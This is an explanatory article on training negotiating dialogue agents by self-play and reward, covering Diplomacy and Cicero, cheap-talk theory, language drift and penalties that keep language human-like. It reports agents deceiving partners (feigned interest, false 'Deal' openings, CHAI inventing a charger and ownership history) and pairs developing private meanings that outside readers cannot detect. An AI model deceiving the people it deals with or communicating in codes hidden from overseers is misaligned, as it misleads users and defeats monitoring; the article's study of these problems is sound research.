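# Controllable dialogue in agents trained by self-play for games of cooperation and competition

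## Games that mix cooperation, competition and talk

The content of controllable dialogue changes in the expected way when someone changes a chosen input, such as the plan the speaker is following. Interest in it comes largely from work on agents (programs that choose actions) that negotiate with people in ordinary language while pursuing their own advantage. These agents have to choose good moves and send messages that relate to those moves. Researchers often train agents to choose moves by reward, with each agent playing copies of itself. Training the dialogue the same way can produce messages that no human understands, a problem called language drift, or fluent messages unrelated to what the agent does next. The best-known attempt to avoid both problems is Cicero, which Meta built for the board game Diplomacy and entered in an online league of human players in 2022.

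### One turn of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for 34 "supply centres" on a map of 75 regions. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. There are no dice, and every army or fleet has the same strength. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, who introduced Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), describe a turn in two stages. First, the players talk privately in pairs about anything they like. Then they all submit their orders simultaneously, telling each unit to hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit's hold or move, or (for fleets) carry an army across water.

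Players talk mostly to arrange support. Suppose Italy has a unit in Greece and wants Bulgaria, where a Turkish army stands. One attacker against one defender is a standoff, so neither unit moves. But Austria has an army in neighboring Serbia. If Austria orders that army to support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria, the attack is two against one and the Turkish army has to leave. Italy could supply the second unit itself, but players start with only three or four units each, and a player without partners often makes no progress.

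So Italy asks Austria to support its move, and Austria, which wants Italian help in Bohemia, agrees. Turkey does not hear this conversation, though it may be having its own with Austria. The rules don't bind Austria to its answer, and because the orders are simultaneous, Italy learns whether Austria kept its word too late to respond that turn. The support also has to match the move exactly. If Italy sends the unit in Greece somewhere else, Austria's order has no effect.

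Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The players divide a fixed total of points, but two of them can both gain at a third's expense. When a game in Cicero's league ended without an outright winner, each player's share was the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If three surviving powers hold 12, 12 and 10 centres, their shares are about 37%, 37% and 26%. If the two larger powers eliminate the smaller one together and finish on 17 each, both rise to 50%. But either of them then needs only one centre from its ally to reach 18 and take all the points.

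Much of the earlier research used no-press Diplomacy, a variant in which players cannot communicate except through their moves.

### Policies, rewards and self-play

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. In the position above, Austria's policy might be to support Italy 80% of the time and attack Greece 20% of the time. The *reward* is the number the agent is trained to increase, here its final share of the score. A *value function* estimates a player's expected score from a given position. If it returns 0.3 for Austria, Austria should finish with about 30% of the score on average, provided everyone plays as the estimate assumes.

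In *self-play*, an agent improves by playing against or alongside copies of itself. In a symmetric two-player game, one policy can play both sides. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, describes this policy as receiving the position from its own side of the board when it plays first and a mirrored version when it plays second. After each batch of games, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to better results, and the improved copy becomes the next opponent.

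A *language model* is a policy over words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. For example, after "could you support me into", a model trained on Diplomacy messages gives "Bulgaria" a far higher probability than an unrelated word.

The last tool is *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy π and a reference policy τ it is

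D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)],

summed over the actions a. If humans support and attack equally often in some position (τ = 0.5, 0.5) and a trained agent supports 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. If humans support only 1% of the time and the agent still does so at 90%, it is about 3.8. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, and in this direction it grows especially large when the agent favours something that humans almost never do. That makes it a useful penalty for keeping a trained policy near human behaviour.

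### Why self-play works in chess and not in conversation

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their own expected score by switching policy while the others keep theirs. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states the minimax theorem, by which every finite game of this type has an optimal strategy, possibly a randomised one, that guarantees its player a certain value whatever the opponent does. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, add that all equilibria of such a game consist of these strategies. It therefore makes no difference which equilibrium self-play reaches. In a balanced game, the resulting policy will not lose on average to anybody, including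 people it has never played.

The guarantee holds only for particular algorithms, and often only for the average of the policies they pass through. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays the best answer to its own latest version cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, and each version is easy to beat. The average over the cycle plays each option a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. The proven algorithms use this kind of averaging, and with enough computing power they can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game.

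Cooperation removes the convenient property. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each chooses a side. The first number in each cell is A's reward and the second is B's:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two drivers meet on a road, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. If the agents in a self-play run happen to lean left early on, keeping left earns them more reward, so they lean further and settle there. Another run with a different random seed can settle on the right. Each agent gets the maximum reward with its own copies, but agents from different sides collide every time they meet. More training does not help, because the rewards do not favour the side that the local population uses.

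Lerer and Peysakhovich call two such conventions incompatible when it is no longer an equilibrium for one player to follow the first while everyone else follows the second. They also produced this incompatibility in a simulated traffic game with ten agents. Separate training runs settled on different sides of the road, and agents scored well with their training partners but worse with agents trained to use the other side.

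Diplomacy has the same structure in many places at once. When two allies attack a region together, one must move and the other support. Either can take either role, but they must agree, because if both support, nobody attacks. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78% over 26 games after a statistical correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a strong agent built from human data, scored 11.0%, below the 14.3% expected from equal play.

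Weakness at the larger game is unlikely to explain that result, because in the reverse match one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. The team also trained a second DORA by the same method with a different random seed. A single copy of each version did badly against six copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. No one has proved that this algorithm reaches an equilibrium with seven players, so the evidence for separate equilibria is indirect. Still, incompatible conventions explain all of these results, including the last three, which lack of skill does not explain.

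Language is the extreme case of a convention, since almost any word could mean almost anything if both sides agree. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an agent trained from scratch in a cooperative game with a free communication channel would almost certainly not end up speaking English. It might still communicate perfectly well with copies of itself.

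### Cheap talk

Sharing a language does not give agents a reason to believe each other. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send and that nobody can enforce. In *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) gives the defining condition that neither side's payoff depends on the message itself, so talk can matter only by changing what the listener does. Cheap talk differs from costly signals, and from what *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes as verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

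Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such talk can convey. In their model, a sender has information that the receiver lacks and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action. In Diplomacy, for example, suppose Austria knows how large an attack Turkey is preparing, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every size equally likely, and Italy must decide how much force to commit. Italy wants to match the attack exactly, while Austria wants it to commit slightly more, by an amount *b*. Each country's loss is the square of the difference between the force Italy commits and the force that country wanted it to commit.

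Austria's reports cannot stay both exact and honest here. If Italy believed precise reports, Austria would add *b* to every one, and Italy would learn to discount them. Vaguer reports can stay credible. With *b* = 0.1, Austria can report whether the attack is below or above 0.3. Italy answers "below" with 0.15 and "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the attack is exactly 0.3, Austria would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers the low response for smaller attacks and the high response for larger ones, so it has no reason to misreport.

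Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives that in the example, the condition at each boundary makes every interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. *N* intervals therefore fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven intervals, and a bias of 0.05 at most three. At a bias of 0.25 or more there is only one interval, so Italy learns nothing from Austria's messages. The theorem still holds, although the original proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

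When players have identical interests, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. In a zero-sum game, talk is worthless. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) observe that economists tend to assume either that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes or that it is never credible, and they reject both assumptions.

Players whose interests are close can communicate informatively, but this is not guaranteed. Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to what it knows and the receiver ignores them. Neither player gains by changing its behavior alone, because the receiver would ignore even informative messages and the current ones contain nothing useful. An agent that learns to talk from reward alone could get stuck in this equilibrium even when both sides would gain from informative talk.

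The model is much simpler than Diplomacy. It has one sender and one round, whereas a Diplomacy player who lies in spring still needs partners in the fall. Also, an Italian player usually most wants to know Austria's plan, which Austria can change after the conversation.

### Plan consistency, promise keeping and informativeness

Because plans can change, whether an agent meant what it said covers several questions. *Plan consistency* is agreement between a message and the plan the agent holds when it sends the message. *Promise keeping* is agreement between the message and the move the agent eventually plays. *Informativeness* is how much a listener can learn from the message about which plan the agent holds. For example, suppose Austria writes to Italy that Serbia will support Greece into Bulgaria. The message is consistent with Austria's plan if Austria intends to give that order when it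 writes, and Austria keeps its promise if it then gives the order.

Austria may intend to give Italy the promised support when it writes the message. If Russia offers something better two minutes later, Austria may move its army from Serbia to Rumania instead, breaking a promise that matched its plan when it was made. Austria may also write the message while planning to attack Greece, then notice a Turkish threat, decide it needs Italy, and give the support. Italy then sees Austria keep its promise, although Austria was lying when it made it.

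A message's informativeness depends on what Austria would have written if its plan had been different. Suppose Italy thinks support and attack are equally likely before the message arrives. If Austria always promises support when it plans to give it, and 20% of the time when it plans to attack, the promise raises Italy's estimate of support from 50% to about 83%. If Austria sends the same promise whatever it plans, the estimate stays at 50%. Italy then learns nothing from the promise, even when it matches Austria's plan and Austria keeps it. A message such as "ok, sounds good" can also be uninformative, since it rarely contradicts any plan.

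A dishonest message can be very informative. If Austria promised support exactly when it was about to attack, a listener who knew this habit could tell from each message whether Austria planned to attack.

Each property also requires different evidence. A researcher can check promise keeping from messages and final orders, which any game record contains. Checking plan consistency requires the plan the player held when sending the message, which is not recorded for human players. Bakhtin and colleagues faced this problem when they labelled human messages for Cicero's training. A player's final orders could differ from a message because the player had lied, or because later messages had changed the plan. If the player is a program, a researcher can read its plan directly. To test informativeness, the researcher can also replace the plan with another, keep the position and earlier conversation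 the same, and see whether the message changes.

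## How self-play training changes an agent's language

Reward training can change an agent's language even in a game far simpler than Diplomacy. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to bargain in English over a few books, hats and balls. The results are early, since the neural networks were tiny by current standards and learned from a few thousand short conversations. But the team tried self-play, added a safeguard for the language, and tested the agents with people.

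### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players must divide five to seven items that both can see. Each player has private values for the items that total 10 points. Some items have value for both players, so they cannot both score 10. They exchange messages until one marks that they have a deal. Each then separately enters the division they believe they agreed on, and if the two entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, which scores zero for both.

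One game in the paper has four books, two hats and a ball. The first player values each hat at 5 and everything else at nothing. The second values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. If the first takes the hats and the second takes the rest, they score 10 and 6. Neither knows the other's values, so they can find this division only by talking.

Lewis and colleagues paid crowd workers to play, and collected 5,808 dialogues. A typical dialogue had six or seven turns of about eight words each. About 80% ended in a deal, and players averaged 6 points.

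### Imitation, reward and rollouts

The team first trained a network to imitate these players. Given the item counts and one player's values, it learned to predict each word of the conversation from the words before it. Another part of the network predicted the final division from the finished conversation. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but compromised too easily.

For the reward stage, the team made two copies of this imitation model. One copy learned while the other stayed fixed as its partner. After each conversation, a standard algorithm called REINFORCE compared the learner's score *r* with its running average μ and adjusted the network in the direction

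Σ γ^(T − t) (r − μ) ∇ log p(x_t),

summed over the words x_t that the learner had produced. *T* is the length of the conversation, and γ, set to 0.95, gives later words more weight. Suppose the learner has averaged 6 points and now scores 8. Every word it wrote becomes more likely, with a weight of 2 for a word at the very end and about 0.7 for a word twenty places earlier. The algorithm has no way of telling which words earned the points. If the learner stumbled into saying "the the hats" in a successful conversation, the repetition becomes more likely too.

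The team kept the partner fixed because updating both copies had made their messages diverge from human language. To guard further against this, the team also ran one imitation update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates.

They also tried a planning method, *dialogue rollouts*, that needs no further training. Before each turn, the agent generates ten candidate messages. For each one, it simulates five continuations to the end of the conversation, using its own network to predict both players' words. It then sends the candidate with the highest average score. If a counter-offer leads to 8 points in four simulations and to no deal (0 points) in the fifth, it averages 6.4 points, so the agent prefers it to accepting an offer worth 5.

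### Better against the machine, worse against people

Average scores for the four versions are below. Failed negotiations count as zero except in the last column.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Score against people | Deals reached with people | Score with people, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
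| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that their reward-trained agents outperform imitation in negotiations with humans holds only for negotiations that ended in a deal. When failed negotiations are included, reward training lowered the imitation model's score from 4.7 to 4.3 and the rollout agent's from 5.2 to 4.6. The agent with both reward training and rollouts did outscore its human partners, who averaged 4.2. But people who played the plain imitation model averaged 5.8, so the tougher agent mostly made its partners worse off without scoring higher itself.

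The goal-driven agents often made the same demand again in different words. This worked on the imitation model, which tended to give in, but people often walked away even though they lost points by doing so. The agents with both methods also annoyed people by opening with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, so "deal" no longer reliably marked agreement even though the English was fluent. The researchers attribute this to the human dialogues, where such openings usually came at the end, so the simulated partner rarely bargained any further after one.

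The best-known tactic is feigned interest. In the game with four books and two hats, the agent valued only the hats but opened by asking for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, the agent conceded the books, which were worth nothing to it, kept the hats and scored 10. Lewis and colleagues found many such cases and describe them as learned deception. *Deal or no deal*, Facebook's announcement of the work, adds that nobody programmed the tactic and that people use it regularly.

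This is fairly weak evidence that reward taught the agent to deceive. The paper does not report how often the tactic occurred, and the imitation data may already have contained it. An agent that just asks for a lot at first would produce the same conversation. Researchers also cannot directly check whether the opening message matches the agent's plan, because the network has no separate plan to compare it with.

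Even with both safeguards, the reward-trained model moved slightly away from human text. Its perplexity on human messages, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. According to the paper, some of that change may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English.

### Did the chatbots invent a language?

Kahn (2026) reports in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that Facebook's researchers changed the set-up of their chatbot experiment and continued the work. According to The Independent, Mike Lewis explained that the team wanted bots that could talk to people. In the summer of 2017, newspapers had reported that Facebook shut down the chatbots after they invented their own language, and some suggested that the researchers had been frightened. Lewis's co-author Dhruv Batra objected at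 the time that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as "unplugging" an AI, as Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) reported.

The paper describes the divergence in a single sentence and does not include the exchange between "Bob" and "Alice" that an article in The Atlantic made famous. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) reprints the exchange, in which Bob's messages are strings such as "i i can i i i everything else", and Alice mostly repeats that balls have zero "to me to me to me". A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal.

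Kahn reads Bob's line as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. That is possible, but the printed exchange does not establish it, because Alice's messages barely change, whatever Bob writes. In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), the linguist Mark Liberman compared the text to what Google Translate produced from nonsensical input, and doubted that the text had the word and sentence structure of a human language. One test of Kahn's reading would be to change Bob's item values and see whether the number of repetitions changes with them, but the paper does not report one.

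The bots had learned English from people before the reward training started, so they moved away from an existing language, which is a smaller change than inventing a new one.

### Why the reward does not protect English

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, report that language drift begins as soon as agents that learned from human text start training for task success. This happens partly because the reward stays the same if the speaker and listener both change what their words mean in the same way.

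In a game with two meanings, a speaker needs either a hat or a book, equally often, and can send the word "hat" or the word "book". The listener hands over one item, and both score 1 if it is the right one and 0 otherwise. If both use the words as English speakers do, they always score 1. They also always score 1 if both swap the meanings, so that "book" means a hat and "hat" means a book. If only one of them swaps the meanings, they score 0. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls the two successful arrangements the game's "signaling systems".

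With *n* meanings and *n* words, the first meaning can take any of *n* words, the second any of the remaining *n* − 1, and so on. That makes *n*! one-to-one codes, or 6 for three meanings and 120 for five. Spare words make the number much larger. With five meanings and a vocabulary of 100 words, there are about 9 billion codes. In each case, all the codes earn the same reward, including the one that matches English.

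*Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) writes the payoff in matrix form, which makes it easy to check that relabelling the words doesn't change it. The matrix *P* has a 1 in row *i*, column *j* if the speaker uses word *j* for meaning *i*, and *Q* has a 1 in row *j*, column *i* if the listener takes word *j* to mean *i*. If all meanings are equally likely, the payoff is proportional to tr(*PQ*), the sum of the diagonal entries of *PQ*. Relabelling the words with a permutation matrix *R* turns *P* into *PR* and *Q* into *R*⁻¹*Q*. Their product is *PRR*⁻¹*Q* = *PQ*, so the payoff stays the same.

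This explains why a pair that has drifted gets no push back towards English. It does not fully explain why a pair that starts in English would leave. Suppose the speaker uses the English word with probability *p*, and the listener reads it the English way with probability *q*. They succeed with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Raising *p* slightly changes the agents' chance of success at a rate of 2*q* − 1. If training starts with both at 0.9, the agents succeed 82% of the time, and each does better by moving closer to English. So a distinction that both agents already make reliably should be fairly stable.

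But at *q* = 0.5 the rate is zero, and the speaker's choice doesn't affect the reward. Random variation in the sampled conversations can then move the listener to 0.4. The speaker now gains by moving towards the swapped code, and the listener soon gains by following. Many changes to English also have no effect on the reward at first. For example, dropping an article or repeating a word doesn't change who gets the hats, but if the repetition happens to appear in successful conversations, the listener can start to respond to it.

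If the listener is fixed, so that *q* stays at 0.9, the speaker always gains by moving towards English, and a speaker that swapped the words completely would succeed only 10% of the time. But the speaker has this incentive only for words that affect what the listener does.

Drift also occurs in much larger models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports it in the reasoning that frontier language models write before they answer. The training rewards only the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

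### Grammar, meaning and private usage

A drifted message can be fluent but false, or it can be fluent and true but still mislead an outsider. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) separated these cases with a picture game. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener picks out which one was described. The team trained small networks as speakers, usually alongside a listener that was also learning, and then had people take the listener's place.

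A speaker trained only by reward, with no human text, succeeded 98% of the time with its own listener on the harder pairs of scenes, but people who received its messages were right 50% of the time, which is chance. A speaker that started from human captions and then trained on reward alone succeeded 82% of the time with its own listener and 62% of the time with people. People had been right 78% of the time with the captioning model before any reward training, so the training made the speaker less useful to humans.

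The first kind of drift, which Lazaridou and colleagues call *structural drift*, affects grammar. The caption-trained speaker produced a message that began "it is camping camping" and continued in the same way. An ordinary language model can detect this from the text alone because it gives such strings a very low probability. The average log-probability of the speaker's messages fell from about −9 to −442.

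*Semantic drift* is a change in what an agent's words mean. One speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", which is grammatical, but used "tree" to mean the ground. Detecting this requires the picture as well as the text, so the researchers used a captioning model to estimate how probable each message was as a description of its scene. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that rewarding agents for fluent text reduced drift somewhat but did not keep their words referring to the right things.

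The remaining kind is *pragmatic drift*, in which a speaker and listener develop a usage private to the pair. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues built a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the target scene, so every message was an accurate description in human English. When only the part that made this choice learned from reward, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When both agents' image-processing networks learned as well, the trained listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The loss for people was small, and the listener's gain was larger, but the pair was still getting information from the captions that people were not.

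In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so people had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right scene. The researchers suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker image. Here *q* = 0.5, since the sentence's ordinary meaning favours neither scene, and the pair can use it for either one without breaking any rule of English.

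Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind of drift to detect from the text, because the grammar is good and the statement is true. For example, two negotiating agents could come to use "let me think about it" as a firm yes, and a person reading the transcript would think they were postponing a decision. Finding the private meaning requires a listener from outside the pair. The gap between how well the trained listener and people understand the messages is only a proxy for this drift, since a network trained on the task might also be better than people at telling similar scenes apart.

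### What the training partner teaches

Fixing the partner helps preserve the language, but the learner then practises against an opponent that never improves. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that this explains why people walked away from Lewis's agents. Since about 80% of the human dialogues ended in a deal, a model that imitates them agrees to almost anything. In one example, the imitation model gave away a hat worth 7 points to it and accepted two books worth nothing. A learner with such a partner has no reason to compromise. When two copies of the reward-trained agent negotiated with each other, both kept repeating their demands.

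The team used the same items, the same human dialogues and the same kind of small network, but varied the reward and the practice partner. Some agents trained for their own points (the "selfish" reward). Others trained for a "fair" reward, equal to their own points minus 0.75 times the gap between the two players' scores. Under the fair reward, an 8–4 division is worth 5 to the player who gets 8, while a 6–6 division is worth 6 to each player. Each agent practised against a fixed partner, either the imitation model, a selfish agent or a fair agent. Conversations that reached 20 messages ended with zero for both players. About 100 people then negotiated with each version.

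| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Human's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

Training against a stubborn partner halved the selfish agent's failures and raised the human's average score by about 1.5 points. Chawla and colleagues argue that refusing to compromise with such a partner ends in zero points, so the agent learns to give way. A fair partner did not have this effect, probably because it also makes concessions. In tests between agents, selfish agents trained with softer partners tended to exploit fair agents.

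Chawla and colleagues call the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner superior to the others. The six agents' own scores did not differ significantly, so its advantage is mainly in what its partners gained. Agents trained with the fair reward had few failures whichever partner they trained with, and people said they liked these agents more. The study measured points and satisfaction but not language drift, so it cannot show whether tougher partners also affected the agents' English.

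An agent that negotiates with many kinds of people would ideally train with many kinds of partner. Chawla and colleagues tried this, but training became unstable when the partner varied. They suspect the conversations were too short for the agent to work out what kind of partner it had.

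## Training methods that keep the language close to human usage

Changing the practice partner affects an agent's language only indirectly. A more direct method lowers the agent's reward when its messages depart from those of a reference model, usually the imitation model it started from. Most alternatives to this penalty date from 2020 to 2022, and researchers tested them on models far smaller than today's.

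### A penalty on unusual messages

Let τ(m) be the probability that the reference model sends message m in some situation, π(m) the trained agent's probability, and r(m) the average reward the message earns. The agent maximises

Σ π(m) r(m) − β D(π ‖ τ),

where D is the KL divergence and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. At β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the starting model drops out of the objective, and nothing in it discourages forgetting.

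The best policy has a simple formula. Writing out D and collecting both terms under one sum turns the objective into

−β Σ π(m) log [π(m) / (τ(m) exp(r(m)/β))].

The terms τ(m) exp(r(m)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper policy:

π\*(m) = τ(m) exp(r(m)/β) / Z.

The objective is then β log Z − β D(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π. The KL divergence D is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest at π = π\*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes π\* as a reference policy tilted towards high-reward responses.

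For example, an agent can ask an ally for support in a plain message, in a vague one, or in a private code that its training partner happens to understand:

| Message | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 0.5 | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 0.5 | 59% | 24% |
| Vague | 39% | 0.5 | 38% | 16% |
| Private code | 1% | 1.0 | 3% | 60% |

The plain and vague messages earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 60 to 39. The odds of the private code against either of them grow by a factor of exp(0.5/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 0.5 and about 148 at β = 0.1. How well the penalty works therefore depends on β, and whoever sets β doesn't know beforehand how much a private code could earn.

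Suppose the code is replaced with a false promise in ordinary English that earns 1.0, and that people send this promise 20% of the time, the plain message 50% and the vague one 30%. The false promise's share under the best policy is 40% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.1. Raising β further brings the share down towards 20% but never below it, because the promise still earns more than the other messages. The penalty depends on how unusual the wording is, so it is small for a lie that people often tell. For lying to carry a large penalty, the reference model would also need the agent's plan as input, and would need to be trained on messages that usually matched their senders' plans.

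There are too many possible messages to list, so training only approximates π\*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which applies a penalty to each word. The penalty is β times the natural log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that word to the reference model's. For a word with a probability of 50% in the trained model and 1% in the reference, the penalty is about 3.9β. The reward is usually given once, at the end of the message.

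Lazaridou and colleagues applied the penalty to the picture-describing speaker whose messages had degenerated into "camping camping". The average log-probability of its messages recovered to about −12, close to its level before any reward training. The sentences were grammatical again, though one wrongly put Mike "on the tent". People who received the messages picked the right scene 69% of the time, compared with 62% without the penalty and 78% with the original captioning model, which had not been trained for reward.

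### Choosing among a fixed model's messages

Another way to keep the language close to human usage is to leave the language model as it is and change only how the agent chooses between its messages, as dialogue rollouts do. Lazaridou and colleagues froze the captioning model and had it generate 20 captions for the target scene. A small additional network then learned from reward which caption to send. The version that worked best with people multiplied the caption's probability under the captioning model by the speaker's learned prediction of how likely a listener was to pick the right scene after reading it.

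People were right 86% of the time with this speaker, compared with 78% with the captioning model and 87% when a program sent them the most distinctive of several human-written captions. The comparison with the KL penalty is not quite fair, because the choosing network was given both scenes, while the speaker trained with the penalty was given only the target. This extra information probably explains part of the difference.

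An agent that chooses from English sentences can still choose a false one, as one of these speakers did with "The tent is in the tree." The three-message example shows roughly what this method can prevent. With 20 candidates, a code with a probability of 1% appears at least once in about 18% of cases, so even an agent that always sends the highest-earning message can send the code no more often than that. A false promise with a probability of 20% appears in about 99% of cases, so the method barely limits how often the agent can send it.

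The frozen model also has to generate at least one message worth sending. A captioning model does this because all its sentences are about the target picture. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to perform poorly with a general language model, which might produce 20 fluent sentences that do not fit the situation.

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to bargaining. Its agent learns from recorded conversations, a method called *offline reinforcement learning*, so it has no practice partner with whom to develop a private code. The recordings come from a data set in which people played buyers and sellers for 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. The team first trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to imitate these dialogues.

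They then trained a *Q-function*, which estimates the total reward the seller can expect after sending a particular message. For each recorded turn, training moved this estimate towards that turn's reward plus the discounted value of the best reply available at the next turn. The reward was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the asking price, with a penalty of 20 if the negotiation ended in a rejection.

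Searching all possible replies for the one with the highest Q-value is risky because the Q-function was trained only on messages that people wrote and may give a meaningless string a very high value. CHAI avoids this by searching only among replies that GPT-2 generates. GPT-2 generates five messages, the program adds five possible prices, and the Q-function scores all 25 combinations. CHAI then picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q). Because GPT-2 samples messages according to its own probabilities, the choice of wording would follow the formula for π\*, with Q as the reward and β = 1, if there were very many candidates, but five give only a rough approximation.

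Against five simulated buyers, the best variant of CHAI made a sale in 89% of negotiations and earned an average of 67% of the asking price, counting failures as zero. GPT-2 without the Q-function scored 33% and 21% on the same measures. Lewis and colleagues' reward-trained agent, retrained for this task, made a sale in 78% of negotiations but earned only 28% of the asking price. An older system that retrieved sentences written by people scored 80% and 66%, so CHAI sold more often but did not earn significantly more. Sixteen people who negotiated with the simplest variant of CHAI rated it 4.3 out of 5 for fluency and 3.9 for coherence, compared with 4.1 and 2.7 for GPT-2 alone. The study with people did not collect sale prices.

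Verma and colleagues acknowledge that CHAI has no incentive to be truthful. In one of their examples, CHAI is selling a phone, and the advertisement doesn't mention a charger or how long the owner has used the phone. When a buyer asks, CHAI replies that a charger is included and that it has had the phone for just a month. Sellers often write such sentences, so GPT-2 readily generates them, and the reward is the same whether or not they are true.

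### Imitating a briefly trained copy

A frozen language model never gets better at writing for the task. *Seeded iterated learning*, which Lu and colleagues introduced, lets it improve in short stages. It begins with a speaker and a listener, the "students", that have both learned from human text, and repeats four steps:

1. Copy both students to make two "teachers".
2. Train the teachers together for reward, for a short time.
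3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many situations, and train the student speaker to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Train the student listener for reward while the new student speaker stays fixed.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner with limited exposure picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions. If a teacher has started to repeat words in a few unusual situations, a student that imitates it only briefly is less likely to learn the habit.

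The main test was a translation game. One network translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both first learn from human translations, then train together on the quality of the German alone, so the English can drift. The researchers scored both the English and the German with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a text's words and phrases match a human translation.

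Ordinary joint training raised the German score, initially 15.7, by 11.3 points but lowered the English score, initially 29.4, by 10.2. Freezing the English speaker prevented this drop but limited the German gain to 5.3. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 and barely changed the English score. In most rounds, an ordinary language model also assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to that of the teacher the student had imitated, as expected if brief imitation filters out irregularities.

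In a simpler game about objects with five properties, imitation interrupted the learning when the teachers' training was too short, and the teachers had already drifted when it was too long. The protection against drift lasts only as long as the procedure continues. When the team stopped it partway and went on with ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

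The student sees no human text after the start. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that such a student came to assign lower probability to human translations than did a model that kept training on human text alongside the reward. But the second model's English collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and giving the human text more weight only delayed this. The collapse came just as the reward and imitation updates began to point in opposite directions. The researchers suspect the cause was a mismatch between the general human translations and the picture captions used in the game.

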